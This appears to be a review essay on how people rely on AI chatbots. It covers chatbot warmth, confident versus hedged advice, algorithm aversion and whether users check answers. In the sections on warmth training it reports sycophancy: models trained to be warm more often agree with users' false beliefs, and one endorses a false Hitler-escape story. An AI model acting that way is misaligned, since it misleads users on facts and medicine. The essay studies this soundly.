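Yazan and colleagues used both right and wrong answers, so the test for selective reliance can be applied. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones by design. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

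The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. One chatbot was neutral, and the other gave the same answers reworded with emojis and emotional language, beginning each one with "Amazing question!" Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Both ratings were above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

Participants agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The estimated effect would raise an even chance of agreeing to about two in three. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on agreement with right answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). But the two estimates were almost the same size, 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones on the scale the analysis used. The results are therefore better read as a possible overall shift in reliance,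 with more agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong, than as an effect on wrong answers alone. Consistent with that, warmth had no measurable effect on how many questions participants got right.

The estimates are uncertain. The analysis adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, which they reported after the task. If the warm manner raised their trust, and that trust led them to agree, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

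#### What predicted checking

Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on who they were. There were 82 who opened a web page other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 who never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such pages and somewhat less likely to consult another AI source, but more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People also searched more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

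Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers measurably affected whether participants checked them. The lack of effect from correctness is more troubling for appropriate reliance, because checking is most useful when the answer is wrong. Participants' own sense of when to doubt the chatbot did not help much either. Thinking a question was too hard for it made them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

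Opening ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy, but people who tended to consult other AI sources did better. The choice of questions may have contributed to this, since the researchers picked them partly because web sources conflicted. For instance, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly say the elephants were first. Searching might have helped more on questions with clearer sources.

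Few participants seem to have noticed the effect of the chatbot's manner. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust its answers, only seven mentioned warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. One said the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### Is warmth evidence of accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained to be warmer were less often right, which suggests that a friendly manner is not a good reason to believe a chatbot more. They had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its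 original version.

The comparison used questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task, and the warm versions got more wrong on all four tasks.

| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
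| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points across tasks and models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats, but the average better reflects the results on ordinary questions.

The Oxford page also shows how two versions of a model answered when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original corrected the claim and said that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the story an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported it.

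#### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Sometimes the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more errors in these cases, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed both a false belief and emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views sycophancy.

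#### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the originals' to 3 points above, depending on the model and condition. They made fewer errors than the warm versions in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. This is good evidence that further training in general did not cause the warm versions' extra errors, but weaker evidence that warmth alone did, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

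The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explains little of the effect. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99. A general loss of knowledge or skill doesn't explain it either, since four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and inconsistent.

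Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with inaccuracy from human writing, since people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. Training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might weaken this association, though nobody has shown that it would. The five models in the study date from 2024, and developers with more elaborate training methods may be able to make a model friendly with less loss of accuracy.

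Each comparison was between two versions of the same model, so the results also do not mean that the friendlier of two different products is less accurate. A strong model with a warm manner may well make fewer mistakes than a weaker, colder one. Users can safely conclude that a friendly manner is no reason to expect an answer to be right.

### More belief in a less accurate chatbot

No experiment described here measured both effects in the same people. Liao and Sundar, and Yazan and colleagues, varied how people received information, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors without any users. These results still allow a rough estimate of the combined effect.

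In the earlier example, a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. Users accept 70% of its answers at random and answer the rest themselves, getting 60% of those right, so they end with 74 right answers. Suppose making the chatbot warmer lowers its score to about 73 and, purely for illustration, raises acceptance to 80%. Users would then end with about 70 right answers and accept about 22 wrong ones, up from 14.

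The harm in this example comes from the chatbot's lower accuracy. If users had still accepted 70% of its answers, they would have ended with about 69, slightly fewer. Believing the chatbot more would do harm only where users are more accurate than it is, which is most likely when they know the subject well or when warmth training has reduced accuracy most on that kind of question.

Those include questions from users who already hold a false belief, a case the usual measures of reliance miss. If someone wrongly thinks ibuprofen is safe with their tablets and a warm chatbot agrees, they have no reason to change their answer, so neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice would show any influence. But the person may leave the conversation more confident and decide not to ring the pharmacist. To detect this harm, researchers would have to record people's confidence and whether they checked,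 as well as their final answers.

The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers should retest a chatbot's accuracy after any change to its manner, including some questions from users who are upset or mistaken. Developers have commercial reasons to make chatbots warm, and they may see such a change as too cosmetic to need new safety tests.

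## How people weigh confident and unconfident advisers

Most predictions about hedging by chatbots come from experiments on how people take advice from other people. Participants generally gave advice less weight than it deserved, but they gave more weight to advisers who sounded sure of themselves. They later held that confidence against an adviser only if they found out that the advice was wrong.

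### Why people discount advice

People usually give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured this by asking 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own answer and one drawn at random from a pool of 50 other people's, and gave a final answer. Although accurate final answers earned a bonus, students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, where 0.5 would treat both opinions equally. All but two students averaged below 0.5.

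Across 129 pooled samples with 17,296 participants in all, the average weight was somewhat higher, at 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found little advice-taking appear less likely to have been published. The weight also depended on how researchers described the adviser, averaging 0.48 for advisers presented as good, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those presented as poor. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so people treated neutrally described advisers much like those presented as poor.

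Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, and in his experiments they did. His explanation also implies that people may discount a chatbot's advice less than that of an adviser who gives only a number, because chatbots usually supply reasons with their answers. Users may find those reasons persuasive whether or not they are sound.

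In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Participants formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. If a mistake damages an adviser's reputation more than a right answer improves it, the adviser has a reason to say in advance which answers are doubtful. However, people may take an admission of doubt as a sign of ignorance.

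### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that certain stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always favored the same outcome but gave a more extreme probability, such as 80% where the first said 65%, so both were right about the same 18 of the 24 stocks.

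In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also raised their estimates of how often an adviser had been right. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that more confident advisers know more and are right more often.

The students saw how the stocks performed, but this did not put them off overconfident advisers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suggest that an overconfident adviser can look better to someone who considers one prediction at a time. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising. In the 65 cases out of 100 where it rises, an adviser who said 80% came closer than one who said 65%. The overconfident adviser also misses by less on average, 41 percentage points against 45.5. Only a score that penalises large misses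 more heavily, such as the average squared error, reveals the overconfidence (0.25 against 0.23, where lower is better). Few people keep such a score, so someone can see every outcome and still not notice mild overconfidence.

Giving more weight to confident advisers is often reasonable. In several earlier experiments where advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt, the more confident ones were also more accurate. This heuristic fails when an adviser can sound confident without knowing more.

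### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

An error can reverse the advantage of confidence if people notice it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on courtroom testimony. In the second, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants first found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the hesitant one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

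The mistake was about a side issue, so it gave participants little direct evidence about who had seen the accident properly, but it did show them how far to trust each witness's confidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is, and then judge an adviser by how well confidence matches accuracy. This takes more thought than preferring confident people. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children aged 5 and 6 did not.

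#### What happens when checking is free, impossible or costly

Sah and colleagues tested whether the ease of checking advice explains why students in Price and Stone's study rewarded overconfidence while participants in Tenney and colleagues' study punished it. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for cautious ones. Over five photographs, accurate advisers were right every time, and inaccurate ones were wrong by 20 to 40 pounds every time. Participants learned the true weight for each photograph.

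Participants rated inaccurate advisers as less credible if they had been confident (2.23) than if they had been cautious (2.84). When advisers were accurate, the confident ones got slightly higher ratings than the cautious ones (4.00 against 3.67).

Participants then judged five more photographs, with advice that was always correct and came with no confidence level or feedback. Those whose adviser had been accurate moved 84% of the way towards this advice, compared with 54% for those whose adviser had been inaccurate. The earlier errors therefore caused under-reliance on good advice. Although caution had protected the inaccurate adviser's ratings, the adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved.

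The second experiment varied how easily 377 participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some were told for free after each of five photographs, some were never told, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, cautious adviser | Statistically significant difference? |
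|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not the advice was right. They gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility rating of 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but moved about equally far towards the advice in both cases. The ratings alone would therefore make participants seem warier of unfamiliar, confident advisers than they were in practice.

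When participants could pay to check, they did so only about 22% of the time. Confidence discouraged checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. Among people who never paid, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for cautious ones, but among those who did pay, the two figures were almost identical. People chose whether to pay, so this comparison does not prove that checking removed the effect of confidence. The evidence that confidence reduced checking is stronger, because Sah and colleagues assigned the advisers at random.

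The advisers in these experiments were extreme cases. Few real advisers are wrong five times in a row while claiming 95% confidence, and people may not notice a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, as in Price and Stone's stock experiment.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

The cautious advisers in these studies admitted doubt about their own answers. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated that doubt from uncertainty in the advice itself. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events such as sports results.

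Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes research in which participants rated advisers who predicted the results of sports games. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said "I am not sure, but" before naming the likely winner than to those who simply named the winner. Other advisers expressed uncertainty about the game by giving a team a 57% chance, calling it "more likely" to win, or predicting that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated this advice as highly as a flat prediction, or higher. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

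One explanation is that "I am not sure" describes the adviser, while a 57% chance describes the game, and an expert can be certain that a game is close. But participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser said "probably", which means almost the same as "more likely". Small differences in wording may therefore matter in ways this distinction doesn't explain.

The results above are mostly ratings of the advice and the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, then measured what people did, in 12 further studies with 17,615 participants. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of them, which makes the results more relevant to AI. Participants made a forecast, saw the model's and, in most of the studies, chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Half the time the model gave only a best guess, such as 45 total points in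 a football game. Otherwise it added a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, participants followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or poor, so the range seems to have led people to rely on the advice more overall, without making them more selective. The range could still help some people. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use it to check their own guesses, and someone who had guessed 90 points would have good reason to reconsider.

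Nobody can know the score of a game in advance, but an expert would know the answer to many questions that people ask chatbots. In a talk on uncertainty and expertise, Rude (2023) predicted that giving a range would help an expert's credibility when the outcome was random and hurt it when the answer was knowable. A pharmacist who said there was a 57% chance that ibuprofen is safe with a particular tablet might sound as though they hadn't looked it up.

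Newer work suggests that variation in an adviser's confidence also matters. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert with lower average confidence, if their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This favours an adviser who is sure of some answers and doubtful about others over one who hedges everything.

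### When hedging should pay

Together, these results predict that admitting doubt lowers an adviser's credibility when people never learn the outcome and protects it when they do. Sah and colleagues' second experiment gives a rough idea of the effect sizes. Without feedback, caution lowered an adviser's credibility by 0.34 points. With free feedback, it raised an inaccurate adviser's credibility by 0.59 points and lowered an accurate one's by 0.14, though the 0.14-point drop was not statistically significant.

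For illustration, suppose credibility changes in proportion to how often the adviser is wrong. If people always learned the outcome, an adviser who sounded equally cautious about every answer would break even at about one wrong answer in five. With the ratings from the first experiment, the break-even rate is closer to one in three. An adviser who was wrong half the time would need people to learn the outcome in about 60% of cases to break even.

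Hedging therefore improves an adviser's credibility only if users get feedback on its accuracy, and even that may not be enough if the adviser is fairly accurate. A chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right would gain almost no credibility by hedging every answer, even if its users checked them all. Caution also did not significantly increase the influence of inaccurate advisers in either experiment, so a hedge may preserve a user's good opinion of a chatbot without preserving their willingness to act on its next answer.

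### When the adviser is an AI

Chatbot users often get no feedback on whether the advice was right. Someone wrongly told that they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets may feel fine that evening, because raised blood pressure usually has no symptoms. If harm appears weeks later, they may not connect it with the conversation. They can ring a pharmacist, but that takes effort, so they are in a similar position to the participants who had to pay to check. Without feedback, people also seem to judge an adviser partly by how often it agrees with them, which would lead them to rate a chatbot more highly for going along with their mistakes.

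Feedback on a chatbot's answers is also harder to use when it comes. Sah and colleagues' participants dealt with one adviser on one kind of question, so an error about one photograph was a reasonable guide to the adviser's accuracy on the next. A chatbot answers questions about thousands of subjects, and a wrong date for a battle is little evidence of how much it knows about medicines.

Human advisers who are confidently wrong may be embarrassed or lose a client, which gives them some reason to claim confidence only when they have it. A chatbot faces no such penalty within a conversation. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but one user's bad experience barely affects that reputation.

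#### Comparisons of human and AI advisers

People discount advice from AI too. *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies) reports that people anchored on their first estimates whether the adviser was an AI or a human, and slightly more when it was a human. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised February 2026), students estimated how much of a partly machine-written news article a human had written. They relied more on advice from ChatGPT than from other students. They may have had good reason, since a language model could plausibly be better at recognising machine-written text.

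Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, found a larger difference among 48 people answering questions about wilderness survival. Participants followed the advice 64% of the time when they thought it came from a chatbot and 31% when they thought it came from a person. A researcher sent both sets of messages, but the supposed person took about 12 seconds to reply, compared with 2 for the supposed chatbot, and made small typing errors. Participants may have followed the supposed person less often partly because that adviser seemed slower and less sure.

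Neither of these last two studies varied the adviser's stated confidence, so they cannot show whether people judge hedging more harshly when it comes from an AI. Other experiments suggest that an AI adviser's confidence also sways people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system that displayed confidence scores, and they were more likely to accept highly confident recommendations even when these were wrong.

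An AI's confidence may also affect people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured participants' confidence in their own answers before, during and after they worked with an AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises the results, participants' self-confidence followed the AI's and stayed high after they stopped working with a confident AI. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it. The human experiments described above measured opinions of the adviser, so they would not have detected users becoming too sure of their own judgement.

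*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on feedback. Over repeated conversations, participants matched their reliance to the quality of an AI adviser only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, their main protection against bad advice was what they already knew. Advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones only if the participant could converse with them and was already confident of the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe because they don't know lacks that protection.

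## What people do after seeing an AI make mistakes

People usually rely on an AI system less after they find out it was wrong. This is sensible if the error shows that the system is worse than their other options. But people also give up systems that are better than the alternative, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### The experiments behind algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. In one, 361 people played university admissions officers. They read facts about real business school applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had later ranked among classmates.

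Before the forecasts that counted, one group of participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more applicants would depend entirely on the model's forecasts or entirely on their own.

The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the task about business school applicants, and 90% to 97% more when ranking U.S. states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This was true even of participants who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. The result also held when participants chose between the model and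 a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. Average confidence in the admissions model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' own forecasts were usually further off than the model's, but seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

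Confidence fell partly because people had started with impossible expectations. In the larger of two airline experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could get only about 6 right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. But seeing forecasts made people less accurate about the size of the model's errors. The model missed by about 4.3 ranks on average. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed 5.1, and those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5. They seem to have noticed how often the model was wrong but not how small most of its errors were.

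### Before people see any errors

People do not generally start out averse to algorithms. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants moved 45% of the way towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference, which they call algorithm appreciation, when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. On average, the 119 researchers they asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

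Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from the 2015 experiments but showed participants no earlier forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66% did.

These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because nobody in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had seen the algorithm err. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts also tended to favour the model or split about evenly. Together, the two papers suggest that people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes.

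In wider reviews, whether people prefer or avoid AI depends on the context. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI that varied strongly with context. According to MIT Sloan, a review of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for a personal approach.

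### Letting people adjust the answer

The all-or-nothing choice in the 2015 experiments may have made the aversion stronger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model for predicting students' test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

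In a later experiment, 47% of participants chose to use the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. This rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2, so the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Participants mostly adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, and they forecast better because more of them used the model.

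Chatbot users can edit an answer, ignore it or keep part of it, so they are more like the people who could make adjustments. The 2015 results may therefore overstate how readily people abandon a chatbot after an error.

However, being able to change the model's answers did not reliably help people pick out the bad ones. One version of the experiment let participants overrule any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked, which resembles accepting or rejecting a chatbot's answers one at a time. This improved accuracy in the test-score task. In the airline task, it raised the share of participants who chose to use the model from 47% to 77%, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not change the model's forecasts, partly because many participants who used the model made large changes.

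### Bidding to use an AI tool that has failed

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to errors by a generative AI tool, which creates new material from a written request. They showed 577 U.S. adults ten sketches of diagrams, each with a prompt supposedly written by another person. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct prediction of whether the tool would produce the right diagram. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

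Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, this time writing the prompts themselves. They earned $0.50 for each correct diagram. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think one use is worth, because a lower bid may make them miss a price worth paying and a higher one may make them overpay.

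People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both decreases were statistically significant.

#### Errors on easy tasks

AI systems can fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on easy diagrams would put people off more than errors on hard ones, because errors on easy diagrams are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

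Easy-task errors made people's questionnaire answers about how much AI would help them significantly less positive. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task ones.

#### How much should the bids have fallen?

Anthis and colleagues do not compare the bids with what the tool was worth, but their figures allow a rough comparison. If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, one use is worth 90% of $0.50, or $0.45. The last column below shows the success rate at which each average bid would have matched the tool's value.

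| Errors seen in ten | Value of one use | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid less than the tool was worth at every error rate, and their bids fell too little as errors increased. From the first row to the last, the tool's value fell by $0.20 but bids fell by only $0.06, so people undervalued the most accurate tool the most. If the random price had been $0.35, a person who had seen one error and bid $0.27 would not have been able to use the tool, even though using it was worth $0.45.

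Several things could make low bids reasonable, though none of them fully explains this pattern:

- **Risk aversion.** Some people would rather keep their money than gamble it, even at good odds. But this should matter least when success is almost certain, and bids fell furthest short after a single error.
- **A small sample.** Ten demonstrations are weak evidence. Someone with no earlier opinion of the tool might reasonably estimate its success rate at 83%, 67% or 50%, using a standard formula that adds one success and one failure to the count. One use would then be worth $0.42, $0.33 or $0.25, which is still a fall of $0.17.
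- **Doubt about their own prompts.** Someone who expected their prompts to work only 60% as often as those in the demonstrations should have bid $0.27, $0.21 or $0.15. This matches the first bid but predicts twice the fall that occurred.

A firm earlier opinion of AI would explain the bids better. They match those of someone who expected the tool to work about 39% of the time before the demonstrations and gave that expectation as much weight as 23 further demonstrations. Participants may well have had that much experience with AI, but not with this tool.

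The bids suggest a different problem from the one in the 2015 experiments, where people reacted too strongly to errors. This difference may come from the experiments' designs. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen errors with people who had seen nothing, while everyone in the newer experiment saw at least one error. The first error may do much of the damage to a system's reputation, and later errors progressively less. Anthis and colleagues had no group that saw ten successes, so their results cannot confirm this.

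The average bids also cover new diagrams of varying difficulty, so they show how much people wanted to use the tool overall, but not whether those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams avoided using it on those in particular.

### Which errors cost the most trust

Two systems with the same error rate can lose different amounts of trust, depending on how serious their errors are and when they happen. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people acted as either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each participant watched an AI system classify 14 images. Most saw it wrongly flag one harmless image as dangerous, while a control group saw no errors.

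Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 when the mistake was serious and 3.27 when it was minor. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came on the last image, compared with 3.35 for a minor mistake in the same place. After an early mistake, people had time to see the system recover. One participant who saw it fail on the first image wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

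It makes sense for people to consider how severe an error is, because whether to rely on a system depends on how much harm its errors do as well as how often they happen. It is harder to justify considering when the error occurred, since the system got 13 of 14 images right whether its error came first or last, and nothing suggested that it was getting worse. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect of timing by arranging for a demonstration to end well.

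The averages make these results look more certain than they are. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting. Participants only rated their trust, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stopped using the system.

University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar effect of severity in a survey of more than 300 working adults. Participants read about relying on an AI system at work. Some read that the system was highly competent, and others read a neutral description. People tended to forgive minor errors, especially if they had read that the system was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply whichever description they had read. But participants only imagined these errors, and people may react differently when a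 mistake has real consequences for them.

#### Confident errors

As with human advisers, an error damages trust more if the system seemed sure of its answer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and immediately learned the result. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

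Confidence was normally a useful guide, with right answers given at 45% to 85% confidence and wrong ones at 20% to 55%. For one group, however, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and had a confidence of 70% or more. The normal pattern returned for the remaining 45 questions.

Those five errors had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2. Another group instead saw five correct answers given with very low confidence. Its bets fell less, but it still earned only 4.2 cents per question.

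Dhuliawala and colleagues use bet size to measure trust in the AI. But participants were betting on their own judgement, and could have bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong. A small bet therefore shows that someone was unsure whether to believe the answer. The confident errors had made the AI's confidence percentage harder to interpret, which is a different harm from making the AI seem less accurate.

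A second experiment varied the number of confident errors. One error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three or more did. Among people who saw five, judgement recovered almost fully. Over the last 20 questions, they correctly judged 90% of the answers, compared with 92% for people who saw none, but they bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

Some of this caution was reasonable, because the participants did not know that the fault was over, and a system that has been confidently wrong five times in a row might be wrong again. Real chatbots rarely make their errors all in a row like this, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a sudden fault than of how they respond to occasional errors.

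### Does doubt lead to checking?

Someone who has seen a chatbot make a mistake could check its answers more often instead of using it less. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it). A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error.

One review shows how little is known about the link between scepticism and verification. All 18 studies it classifies examined reliance and six examined verification, but only two examined scepticism, and neither of those examined verification. When people relied less on an AI system, researchers often had to infer that those people had become more sceptical.

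The available evidence suggests that general doubt about AI does little to protect people from its mistakes. In one reviewed experiment, a message discrediting AI as a source of information made people trust it less in general, but the AI-generated misinformation they then read influenced them about as much as before.

Outside the laboratory, courts in several countries have punished lawyers for submitting legal references that language models invented. A public database listed 1,434 cases involving invented material by mid-May 2026. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their references and can usually do so quickly, yet many evidently did not. The database cannot be used to measure how common this failure is, because it omits lawyers who catch an invented reference before filing.

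Blanchard and colleagues found more promising results when people learned where a system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments in three areas and found that descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately. Unlike a general warning, these descriptions told people which answers to check.

### When an error shows where a system fails

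A chatbot's errors can make people rely on it more selectively if the errors follow a learnable pattern. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in the earlier example are about drug interactions, and the chatbot gets only 6 of those right but 74 of the other 80.

A user who works out this pattern can answer the 20 drug questions alone, getting 12 right, and accept the chatbot's other answers, for a total of 86. Someone who learns only that the chatbot makes mistakes might reject 20 answers at random and would end with 76. Knowing the pattern helps only if the chatbot does worse on those questions than whatever the user would rely on instead. If the chatbot had got 14 of the 20 drug questions right, a user who answered them all alone would have scored two points lower.

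Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly users can see what a tool can and cannot do. People can understand and rely on a tool that fails in different places than a person would. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it is for. In the experiment, participants could probably spot a pattern of errors on easy diagrams about as readily as one on hard diagrams, which may be why the two had similar effects on bids. Anthis and colleagues propose testing errors that follow a less obvious pattern or none at all, and expect these to reduce use more.

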